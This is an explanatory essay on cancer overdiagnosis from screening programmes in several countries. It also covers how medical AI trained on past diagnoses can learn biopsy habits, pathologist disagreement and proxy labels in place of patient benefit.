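Treatment harmed some of the children and killed a few. Three of the 149 German children whose tumours were found by screening died, all from complications of treatment, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. Nishio, Mimaya and colleagues (2006), in *Results for 79 patients with neuroblastoma detected through mass screening*, describe a Japanese hospital where none of the 79 infants died of the tumour but two died of the treatment. Twenty of the 67 treated infants had complications. In 1997 the hospital began monitoring some tumours instead of treating them. Among the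 12 children still being monitored without treatment when the study ended, two tumours had disappeared, nine had shrunk and one was the same size. Only two of the 20 children with complications had them after the policy changed.

Hero, Simon and Spitz later followed 93 infants who had not had their tumours removed. In 44 of them the tumour regressed by itself, sometimes only after more than a year. In 28 it grew locally and in 11 it spread. The researchers could not predict from the known risk factors which tumours would regress, grow or spread, but 99% of the infants survived for at least three years because doctors could still treat the tumours that got worse.

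Japan stopped screening infants for neuroblastoma in 2003. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) reports that diagnoses among children under one in Osaka rose from 28 per million a year in the late 1970s to 221 in the early 1990s. After screening ended, diagnoses fell back to 28 and deaths did not rise.

Some Japanese studies did find lower mortality among screened children. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* reports that 19 per million screened children had died of neuroblastoma by the age of eight, compared with 33 per million unscreened children. Katanoda describes another comparison in which mortality was 72% lower among participants. But only about 10% of families in that study had declined the test, and their children may have been at higher risk of dying from other causes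 too. The researchers planned to check this, but the health ministry refused them access to the death certificates. The German trial largely avoids this selection problem because it counted every child in the screening states, including those whose parents declined the test.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It never covered thyroid cancer, but at about the same time clinics began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a gland in the neck. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* found that people who went for breast screening were more likely to have had their thyroid scanned.

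Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"*, reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea was 15 times as high in 2011 as in 1993, while deaths from the disease stayed about level. The national cancer registry recorded a similar rise, from 6.3 diagnoses per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012 (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021, *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*).

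A real epidemic could also raise the number of diagnoses, but it would not be concentrated in the regions where more people had ultrasound scans. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) used a survey of 226,873 people to compare the country's 16 regions. Regions where more people had been scanned had more diagnosed thyroid cancer (a correlation of 0.77), and the increase was entirely in papillary cancer, the most common and usually mildest type. The correlation between scanning and thyroid cancer deaths was −0.08, but with only 16 regions and few deaths, the true figure could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.63.

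Over a longer period the death rate has not been flat. Choi, Kim and colleagues, in *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*, found that it rose from 0.19 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 0.77 in 2002, and then fell to 0.36 in 2020. They suggest that earlier detection and better treatment may explain the fall. Suppose that screening deserves all the credit for it. The fall comes to about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and the rise in annual diagnoses between 1999 and 2012 was about 57 per 100,000. That is still more than 100 additional diagnoses for each death prevented. (The two studies adjust for age differently, so the ratio is only rough.)

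The diagnoses had lasting consequences. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid in 66% of them, and 92% were prescribed thyroid hormone for more than 90 days.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues suggest that Korea may now have gone too far in the other direction, and that doctors may be missing dangerous cancers. Thyroid cancer diagnoses peaked at 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 and fell to 50.6 by 2015. Among patients diagnosed in 2013, 0.76 per 1,000 died of thyroid cancer each year, compared with 2.70 per 1,000 among those diagnosed in 2018.

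However, their death rate is per patient diagnosed, so it has the same weakness as a survival rate. Even if the number of deaths stayed the same, a fall in diagnoses from 91.9 to 50.6 would raise the rate by about 80%, from 0.76 to roughly 1.4.

Differences in follow-up time probably account for some of the remaining rise. The data ended in December 2019, so patients diagnosed in 2018 had been followed for at most two years, a period that includes the early deaths of people who arrived with advanced disease. Patients diagnosed in 2013 had been followed for several more years, which brought their average down. But deaths within one year of diagnosis also became more common after 2015. Having fewer harmless cases can explain that increase, while differences in follow-up can't.

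The rise also occurred only in patients who had their whole thyroid removed or had no surgery. Meanwhile, surgeons were removing only part of the gland in more patients, and by 2018 partial removal made up 57% of operations. If the low-risk patients moved to partial removal, the other two groups would be sicker on average, as in the stage migration described earlier.

Korean doctors may still be missing dangerous cancers. The study had no data on cancer stage. Deaths from thyroid cancer in the general population continued to fall until at least 2020, but they may be slow to rise even if doctors are missing such cancers. Choi and colleagues cite research in which deaths from thyroid cancer peaked around 10 and 20 years after surgery. A rise in deaths per 100,000 people over the next decade would be much stronger evidence of harm than a rise in deaths per patient.

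### Prostate and lung cancer

Screening can be useful even if it overdiagnoses some people. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer offered men repeated blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises in prostate cancer. The study began in 1993, and its main analysis covers 162,236 men in eight countries who were aged 55 to 69 when they joined.

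*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) found that, after a median of 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). ReachMD's *Implications of Prolonged PSA Screening on Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (2025) gives the absolute figures as 1.4% in the screening group and 1.6% in the control group. But the screening group had 30% more diagnoses. For every 456 men invited to screening, one fewer died of prostate cancer and 12 more were diagnosed with it.

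Those 12 men do not include the one whose death screening prevented, who would have been diagnosed anyway. After 23 years, the youngest participants were in their late seventies, so lead time can explain few of the additional diagnoses, and most of the 12 men were probably overdiagnosed. Whether preventing one death justifies 12 such diagnoses depends on how doctors treat the 12 men, and active surveillance reduces the harm to them.

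The PSA test also produces many false positives. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC analysis demonstrates long term mortality benefit of PSA screening* reports that 28% of the screened men had at least one positive test, and that only 24% of biopsies found cancer. The other 76% of biopsies found no cancer, so they were not cases of overdiagnosis, although the article describes these results as a sign of it.

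The results of prostate cancer screening differ between places. *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* reports that screening in Gothenburg cut prostate cancer deaths by about 30% over 22 years, with nine diagnoses for each death prevented. *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening* notes that screening had no significant benefit in Finland, which enrolled the most men of any country in the European trial.

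Screening heavy smokers for lung cancer has a better record. It uses low-dose CT, a scan that builds a detailed image of the lungs from X-rays. *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers* combined eight randomised trials with more than 87,000 participants, including the American trial described above. Lung cancer deaths were 20% lower with CT than with no screening, and 12% lower across all the trials, some of which compared CT with chest X-rays. The trials did not establish that CT reduces deaths from all causes, although these deaths were lower with CT in most of them.

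CT screening for lung cancer also overdiagnoses people, but its ratio of harm to benefit looks far lower than that of prostate cancer screening. *Population impact of lung cancer screening in the United States* simulated a national programme and projected that it would avoid 62,425 deaths and overdiagnose 9,054 people, or about one overdiagnosis for every seven deaths avoided.

The same scan can do much worse in people at low risk. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* examined the spread of CT screening among Asian women. Diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer rose more than sixfold, but diagnoses of late-stage cancer did not fall, and the researchers concluded that virtually all the additional cancers were overdiagnosed. They point out that the large trials had protocols to limit overdiagnosis, under which doctors monitored small nodules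 and biopsied them only if they grew. Clinics outside the trials may biopsy sooner. Smokers are also more likely to have dangerous cancers, so a benefit measured in smokers is weak evidence that scanning helps people at low risk.

### Counting the excess

The simplest way to measure overdiagnosis is to wait until screening has stopped and lead time has run out, then subtract the total number of cancers diagnosed in the unscreened group from the total in the screened group. Suppose two groups of equal size would each have 20 diagnoses a year without screening, and one is screened for five years. By the end of screening, that group has had 150 diagnoses and the other 100. Of the extra 50 cancers, 40 would have surfaced over the next five years and 10 are harmless. Over those five years, the screened group has only 60 more diagnoses, while the other has another 100. The totals after ten years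 are 210 and 200, and the difference is the 10 harmless cancers.

Doing the subtraction at year five would give 50 overdiagnosed cancers, five times the true number. The subtraction can also give too low a number. If the unscreened group is offered a screen at the end of year five, it may have 50 additional diagnoses, and the excess then disappears even though both groups contain overdiagnosed people.

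This second problem has affected real trials. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* describes a review of eight randomised trials of mammography. Many years later, the screened group still had more cancers in trials where the control group never had screening, but this excess had disappeared in trials that offered the control group screening at the end.

The European prostate trial shows how much the answer can change over time. In the first row of the table, taken from *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*, 8.2% of the screening group and 4.8% of the control group had a diagnosis.

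| Median follow-up | Diagnoses, screening group relative to control | Prostate cancer deaths, screening group relative to control | Men invited per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1.71 | 0.81 | not given |
| 11 years | 1.63 | 0.79 | 1,055 |
| 23 years | 1.30 | 0.87 | 456 |

Early results overstated how many extra diagnoses PSA screening caused and understated how many deaths it prevented. Over time, some men in the control group developed symptoms and were diagnosed too, which narrowed the gap. The number of deaths prevented also grew. Much of the early excess in diagnoses was lead time, but lead time can't easily explain a 30% excess after 23 years.

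Lung trials have mostly been shorter. Guessous and Cornuz say that the two groups may need 10 to 15 years to even out, and that no lung trial had yet run long enough. *Screening for lung cancer*, a systematic review, found estimates of overdiagnosis from −4% to 67%, partly because some studies stopped counting after three to five years. (An estimate is negative if the unscreened group happens to have more cancers.)

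A national programme adds another difficulty because screening never stops. It keeps bringing forward diagnoses among women in their fifties, so they will always have more diagnoses than unscreened women of the same age. To estimate overdiagnosis, researchers have to subtract from this excess the later shortfall in diagnoses among women too old for screening, and some studies did not do this.

### Modelling lead time

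The alternative to waiting is to estimate how many cancers screening should have detected early and count any beyond that number as overdiagnosed. *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* used a model to predict that screening infants once, at six months, would find about 40 cases per million if every tumour would eventually cause symptoms. Programmes in Japan and Quebec were finding far more, which suggested that most of the tumours they found would never have caused symptoms.

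Newer models simulate people moving between states: they start without cancer, may develop one that a test can detect, and may later have symptoms. Some models also include tumours that never progress. Researchers set the test's sensitivity and the rate of each transition so that the model reproduces the numbers of cancers found at screening and between screens in real programmes. They then calculate how many of the screen-detected cancers would have caused symptoms before the person died of something else.

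A simplified version fits on one line. Let w be the share of screen-detected cancers that never progress. Suppose that the others would cause symptoms at a constant rate s per year, and that people die of other causes at a constant rate m. Then

share overdiagnosed = w + (1 − w) · m / (m + s).

Suppose that 5% of screen-detected cancers never progress and the rest would cause symptoms after four years on average, so that s is 0.25. The share of cancers that are overdiagnosed is then 7% if 0.5% of women die of other causes each year, as might be true in their fifties, and 15% if 3% do, as might be true in their late seventies. For the older women, the share rises to 23% if the cancers that progress would take eight years on average to cause symptoms instead of four.

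Nobody can observe w or s directly. Sensitivity and sojourn time are hard to separate, as the previous section explained, and a tumour that never progresses looks much like one that progresses very slowly, so models of breast cancer disagree. *Overdiagnosis in the population-based organized breast cancer screening program* fitted a model to 25 years of data from Stockholm and concluded that only 36 of 8,305 screen-detected invasive cancers, or 0.43%, were non-progressive. That figure does not include women with progressive cancers who would have died of something else first. *Non-progressive breast carcinomas detected at mammography screening* cites an American simulation in which about 42% of all breast cancers had limited malignant potential.

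### How much breast cancer is overdiagnosed?

Ryser and colleagues modelled data from 35,986 American women who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 breast cancer diagnoses. They estimated that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers, or about one in seven, would be overdiagnosed if women had a mammogram every two years from 50 to 74, as Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*. The share rose from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last, mostly because of women dying of other causes. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* attributes about two-thirds of the overdiagnosed cases to tumours that were progressing too slowly to matter, and the other third to tumours that weren't progressing at all.

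*A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) put the figure for England at 3.7%. It compared the screening histories of 57,493 women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010 or 2011 with those of 105,653 women of the same age from the same areas. In the year after a screen, a woman's odds of a diagnosis were 2.34 times those of a woman who had never attended screening. In the second year they were 0.40 times as high, because screening had already found many of the cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed then. The odds then returned to normal over about seven years. The study combined these ratios with national figures to estimate the total number of cancers women would have by the age of 77, with and without seven screens between 50 and 70.

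One correction lowered their estimate from 9.5% to 3.7%. Women whose last screen was more than nine years earlier had odds of diagnosis 1.05 times those of women who had never attended. A screen that long ago should no longer affect the number of diagnoses, so the researchers inferred that women who attend screening have a slightly higher risk to begin with, and divided all their odds ratios by 1.05. The confidence interval for the 1.05 ran from 0.99 to 1.11, so there may have been no difference to correct for.

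The result also seems to contain an error. The study's year-by-year figures add up to 9,699 cancers per 100,000 screened women and 9,474 per 100,000 unscreened women, a difference of 225. The calculation in the text uses 9,438 for the unscreened women, apparently because two digits were swapped, and gets 261. With 9,474, the share would be about 3.2%. This change is small compared with the published confidence interval, which runs from 0.8% to 17.4% and includes the American estimate.

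The English study also shows how the choice of denominator changes the figure. Its excess of 261 cancers per 100,000 women can be written in four ways:

| Denominator | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| Women invited, of whom 70% attend | 1.8 per 1,000 |
| Women who attend every screen | 2.6 per 1,000 |
| All breast cancers in women who attend | 2.7% |
| Screen-detected breast cancers | 3.7% |

A woman deciding whether to accept a screening invitation may want the second figure, while a woman whose cancer has just been found at screening would want the fourth. Newspapers and reviews often compare percentages from different rows.

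Other methods give higher figures. Blyuss and colleagues cite an independent British review of the randomised trials, which estimated that 11% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening were overdiagnosed. *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* modelled data from a Swedish trial and estimated that about 12% of diagnosed cancers were overdiagnosed. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) compared areas with and without screening, which was possible because for many years only a fifth of the Danish population was offered it. Before adjustment, the rate of breast cancer in women aged 50 to 69 was 35% higher in the screened areas.

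| Study | Method | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overdiagnosis in the population-based organized breast cancer screening program* | Model, Stockholm | 0.43% | Screen-detected invasive cancers; non-progressive ones only |
| Blyuss and colleagues | Case–control study, England | 3.7% | Screen-detected cancers |
| British independent review | Excess in randomised trials | 11% | Cancers in women invited |
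| *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* | Model of a Swedish trial | 12% | Cancers diagnosed |
| Ryser and colleagues | Model, United States | 15.4% | Screen-detected cancers |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Screened and unscreened areas, Denmark | 35% | Cancers expected without screening |

The Danish figure is less extreme than it looks. If 100 cancers would be expected without screening and 135 are found, the extra 35 are 26% of the cancers found. The programmes also differ. England screens women every three years, and according to Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, the English researchers acknowledged that annual screening or a higher age limit could increase overdiagnosis.

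Estimates of the balance between benefit and harm vary less than these percentages might suggest. In the model of the Swedish trial, screening 1,000 women over 20 years prevented 8.8 deaths and overdiagnosed 4.3 women. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, a cohort study, reported 1.25 women overdiagnosed for each death avoided.

### Welch, Kopans and the missing baseline

The most heated argument is about the United States, which has no unscreened regions to compare with screened ones. In 2012 Archie Bleyer and Gilbert Welch estimated what the rate of breast cancer would have been in 2008 if mammography had never been introduced. They took the rate in 1976 to 1978, before screening became common, and assumed it would have risen by 0.25% a year. The actual rate was much higher, and they concluded that about 70,000 women had been overdiagnosed in 2008. In a later paper Welch and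 colleagues assumed no underlying rise.

Daniel Kopans, a radiologist at Harvard, attacked both papers in *New NEJM paper offers rehash on 'overdiagnosis'*. He argues that 1976 to 1978 was an unusually bad baseline. After the wives of the president and vice president were diagnosed with breast cancer in 1974, many women rushed to be examined. The rate then dipped because doctors had already found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced in the baseline years. Kopans prefers to use Connecticut's cancer registry, where invasive breast cancer had been rising by 1% a year since 1940. He says that if that trend had continued, the rate in 2008 would have been higher than the observed rate, which would mean that invasive cancer was not overdiagnosed.

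The small difference between growth of 0.25% and 1% a year compounds over three decades. A rate of 100 in 1977 would reach 108 by 2008 at 0.25% and 136 at 1%. If the observed rate were 130, the first assumption would imply that 22 of the 130 cancers were overdiagnosed, and the second that none were.

The interpretation of advanced cancer rates depends on the same choice. Welch and colleagues found that the rate of metastatic breast cancer had hardly changed, and took this as evidence that screening was not catching dangerous tumours in time. Kopans replies that metastatic cancer should also have risen by 1% a year, so a flat rate is a large improvement. A rate that stayed level from 1977 to 2008 would then be 26% below the expected one.

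Kopans is right that the size of Welch's estimate depends on a baseline nobody observed, and that national rates don't show which women had mammograms. But his baseline is also an extrapolation, and a trend from 1940 may not have continued unchanged to 2008. He also objects that nobody has seen an invasive breast cancer found by mammography disappear on its own. But doctors treat nearly all of these cancers before anyone could see this, and in Ryser's model most of the overdiagnosed women had tumours that would still have been growing when the women died of something else.

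## What does a model learn when its labels are past diagnoses?

Developers train medical AI on records from the kinds of clinics and screening programmes that have overdiagnosed people. In those records, harmless and lethal tumours have the same label.

### From tissue to training set

In early 2020, researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their AI system was better than radiologists at identifying breast cancer on mammograms. They had trained it on tens of thousands of mammograms, each labeled "cancer" or "not cancer". In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Gilbert Welch and the dermatologist Adewole Adamson explain that the labels came from pathologists, who examined biopsy tissue under a microscope after an abnormal mammogram and decided whether it was cancer.

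A screen-detected tumour therefore enters the data as a cancer only if the woman turns up for screening, a radiologist recalls her, a doctor samples the right spot, and a pathologist calls the sample cancer. Someone then reduces the pathologist's report to one of a few categories. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes an unusually careful version of this step. Three pathologists separately read 240 slides of breast tissue, then held several meetings to agree on one diagnosis for each. The researchers sorted 14 possible diagnoses into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer), DCIS and invasive cancer. A dataset with only "cancer" and "not cancer" keeps even less detail, and whoever builds it must decide whether DCIS counts as cancer.

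Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that even careful labelling cannot produce the label patients need. Doctors and patients use "cancer" to mean a tumour that will cause symptoms and death if untreated, but pathologists define it by how cells and tissue look at one moment. Training rewards a model for matching the pathologist, so even a model that matched every time would be no better than the pathologist at telling which tumours will progress. Healthcare IT News quotes their prediction that machine diagnoses will be more consistent than human ones but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth".

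The argument doesn't require the algorithm to be worse than a human expert, and it applies most clearly to a model that always agrees with the expert. The same news article summarises the worry differently, as a risk that algorithms will call something cancer when an expert would recognise it as harmless.

Pathologists grade tumours as well as naming them because a tumour's appearance carries information about its future, but a yes-or-no label leaves out the grade. There is also no agreed definition of cancer on which to base the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the definition as contested, partly because cancers develop in such different ways.

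### When pathologists disagree

Even as a description of tissue, the label is least reliable for the early lesions that screening tends to find. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, describes an American study in which 115 pathologists read slides from 240 breast biopsies. They agreed with an expert panel on 75.3% of readings. They diagnosed atypia as DCIS 17.1% of the time and benign samples without atypia as DCIS 2.2% of the time.

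The study deliberately included many difficult cases. The ASCO Post reports that with the usual mix of biopsies from women in their fifties, pathologists would disagree only about 8% of the time, more often by rating a lesion too severe than too mild. Agreement would be 97.1% for benign tissue without atypia, the most common result.

Skin biopsies produce more disagreement. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) gave 187 American pathologists slides of moles and melanomas. At least eight months later, they gave many of the pathologists the same slides again without telling them that the slides were the same.

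| Class | Example | Readings that matched the expert panel | Diagnoses the same pathologist repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 76.7% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35.2% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 59.5% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63.2% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 82.6% |

Thirty-six pathologists gave one slide 18 different diagnostic terms, though many of these terms lead to the same treatment. The test set was also harder than everyday practice, where most biopsies are of ordinary moles. Elmore and colleagues estimate that an expert panel would confirm 82.8% of skin biopsy diagnoses in the general population, judge 8.0% too severe, and judge 9.2% not severe enough.

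*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies et al., 2025) shows how such disagreements turn into training labels. Eight expert pathologists classified 792 suspicious skin lesions from German hospitals, and the results were published as a dataset for AI research. All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), but on only 10 of the 73 that ended up with the label "non-invasive melanoma". The share of lesions that each expert called non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%, although all eight saw the same images.

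For 72 lesions, no diagnosis got five votes, and the most experienced pathologist made the final decision. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and labeled 37 of the 72 lesions as invasive melanoma, almost a fifth of the invasive melanomas in the dataset. Those labels may well have been right, but a model trained on the dataset will partly learn one person's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

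Disagreement among pathologists is a different problem from overdiagnosis. Getting them to agree would make the labels less noisy, but it wouldn't add any information about what later happens to patients.

### Who gets a biopsy

Verification bias arises when mainly the people who seem likely to have a disease get the definitive test. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have cancer, and a test flags 80 of them along with 500 people who don't have it. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity about 95%. Doctors biopsy everyone the test flags, but only 5% of the others. Among the people biopsied, there are 80 true positives, 500 false positives, 1 false negative and 470 true negatives. A study that counts only these people will report a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 48%.

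Following up the people without biopsies reduces the problem for tumours that go on to cause symptoms. But a harmless tumour never surfaces, so it gets the label "cancer" only if a radiologist notices it and sends the woman for a biopsy. For a harmless tumour with appearance x, then, assuming that a biopsy always identifies it,

P(label "cancer" | x) = P(biopsy | x).

A model trained on these labels learns which harmless tumours radiologists tend to biopsy.

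The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a related mismatch between the diagnoses in the records and the ones doctors want to predict, which are those patients would get if everyone had timely and accurate tests. Ignoring this difference makes a model look more accurate than it is. But in cancer screening, predicting the ideal diagnosis could make overdiagnosis worse. Biopsying everyone thoroughly would remove verification bias, but it would also find many of the silent tumours that otherwise turn up only at autopsy, and the dataset would label all of them "cancer".

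### Records of suspicion

In health records, a doctor's suspicion can affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model had apparently relied on signs that doctors were already responding.

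An order for a blood test may be in the record only because a doctor already suspects sepsis. The order is there when the model makes its prediction, so this differs from the familiar error of training a model on information from the future. Yang and colleagues warn that the fall in AUC isn't an exact measure of the effect, because leaving out later predictions also changes the mix of patients and times. The problem also varies between models. In a similar test of an updated version, the AUC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

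Deleting test orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the label may also depend on what doctors did. The date of a patient's first antibiotic, for example, records a decision to treat, and a cancer code in a health record exists only because someone investigated. In South Korea, people who went for breast screening were more likely to have had a thyroid scan, so a model trained on Korean records might correctly learn that breast screening predicts a thyroid cancer diagnosis.

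Such a feature can make a model better at predicting diagnoses and worse at predicting who will come to harm. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that a developer should leave a feature out if its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs once the other features are taken into account. For example, if people who go for screening have more thyroid diagnoses but are healthier and less likely to die of thyroid cancer, a developer should leave screening attendance out of a model meant to identify dangerous cancers. But checking this rule requires data on the true outcome.

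### When cost stood in for health

The best-measured case of a badly chosen label is the use of medical costs to represent medical need. Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm that used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Health systems used the predicted cost as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

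Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But at the score where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had more difficulty getting care. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately therefore had to underestimate how ill they were. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

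The researchers then trained new models on different labels, including the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, including those it wasn't trained on. The models differed most in predicting costs. The 3% of patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on chronic conditions. It would therefore have been hard to tell from ordinary accuracy figures that the cost label was a bad choice. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, and a label combining cost and health reduced it by more than four-fifths on one measure.

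*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) says that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds. Overdiagnosis is harder to detect for the same reason, since a model can predict its label well and still steer treatment to the wrong people. But using cost as the label left ill people without help, whereas using cancer diagnoses can lead doctors to treat people who would never have become ill.

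The two cases also differ in whether anyone can check the label. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The software used cost in place of need. The study could measure and largely correct this second substitution because the records contained blood tests and diagnoses that showed how ill people were. Overdiagnosis comes from the first substitution, which uses need in place of benefit. No record shows what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, so developers can't correct this substitution by switching to a better column in the data.

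### Diagnosis and benefit

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as a mammogram and her age. Training on past diagnoses pushes the model's output towards P(diagnosis | x), the share of patients with the same x whom doctors diagnosed with cancer. The decision whether to look for the cancer and treat it early depends on a different quantity:

benefit(x) = E[Y₁ | x] − E[Y₀ | x].

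Y₁ is a patient's outcome with early treatment, for example in years of healthy life, and Y₀ is the same patient's outcome without it. A patient who isn't treated early still gets treatment if the tumour later causes symptoms. E is the average over patients with the same x.

Leaving aside the harm of biopsies that find nothing, the two quantities are related by

benefit(x) = P(diagnosis | x) × [s · G − (1 − s) · L],

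where s is the chance that a diagnosed tumour would ever have caused symptoms, G is the average gain from treating such a tumour early, and L is the average loss from treating a harmless one. All three can vary with x. Suppose a model has to rank two kinds of lesion:

| | Lesion A | Lesion B |
|---|---|---|
| P(diagnosis given x) | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that a diagnosed tumour would cause symptoms (s) | 5% | 80% |
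| Gain if it would (G) | 3 healthy years | 3 healthy years |
| Loss if it would not (L) | 0.2 healthy years | 0.2 healthy years |
| Net benefit per 100 patients | −3.6 healthy years | +94.4 healthy years |

Suppose 90 of 100 patients with lesion A get a cancer diagnosis. With early treatment, 4.5 of them gain three years each, or 13.5 years in total, but the other 85.5 lose a total of 17.1 years. Of 100 patients with lesion B, 40 get a diagnosis. Treatment gives 32 of them a total of 96 more years, and the other eight lose a total of 1.6 years. A perfectly calibrated model gives a probability of diagnosis of 0.9 for lesion A and 0.4 for lesion B, so a clinic with a cut-off of 0.5 would investigate lesion A, where treatment does harm on average, and ignore lesion B, where it helps. More training data with the same kind of label won't change this, because both probabilities are already correct.

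The ranking need not reverse like this. If s, G and L were the same for every lesion, and treatment helped on average, ranking by diagnosis would also rank by benefit. The two rankings would also agree if the lesions that doctors diagnose most confidently were the most dangerous, which is partly true. Pathologists agree more often about invasive breast cancer than about DCIS or atypia, and screening tests tend to be more sensitive to more developed disease. A reversal is more likely among small, early lesions, where a more sensitive model also has the most room to find additional cases.

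Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The number of cancers found may track benefit to patients fairly well while doctors find mostly symptomatic disease. But once developers train models to raise that number, the models can also raise it by detecting harmless lesions that nobody had noticed before.

### Would different labels help?

A model trained on past diagnoses needn't make overdiagnosis any worse, as long as nothing else changes. If it flags exactly the women whom radiologists would have recalled, the same number are overdiagnosed, and the radiologists have more time for other work. A more consistent reader might even reduce overdiagnosis, since pathologists overcall breast biopsies more often than they undercall them.

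But Adamson and Welch expect faster and cheaper reading to lead to more testing. If a screening programme overdiagnoses 2 in every 1,000 people and cheap software lets it screen twice as many similar people, it will overdiagnose twice as many, even though the software is no more aggressive than the doctors. Cheap ultrasound scans had this effect on thyroid cancer in South Korea without any AI. Nor does AI always reproduce current practice: in the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it. (The next section looks at which cancers these were.)

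Developers could also change the label, for example by counting only invasive or high-grade cancers as positives. A model trained this way would not be rewarded for finding most lesions like A, which is an improvement. Changing the label has also helped elsewhere. Slides published by the National Academies describe a model trained to predict patients' own pain scores from knee X-rays. The model accounted for much of a gap in pain that doctors' standard grades had left unexplained.

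Grading cancers is less reliable than it sounds, however. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review of 12 studies, covering 1,301 lesions, in which pathologists varied substantially in how they graded DCIS. A grade also describes tissue at only one moment, and it doesn't show how long the patient would otherwise live. A high grade doesn't mean that finding the tumour early will help, either. Some of the lethal neuroblastomas in infants resisted treatment even when they were small. A model trained to find only those would have identified dangerous tumours without saving anyone, so s would be high but G would be close to zero.

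Adamson and Welch propose having a diverse panel of pathologists read every biopsy in the training set and using three labels: everyone agrees that it is cancer, everyone agrees that it isn't, or they disagree. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports that the pathologist would look harder at lesions the panel disagreed on, and the oncologist might treat them more conservatively. In the Miami Herald, Adamson and Welch add that patients with an early-stage cancer should be more optimistic if pathologists disagreed about it.

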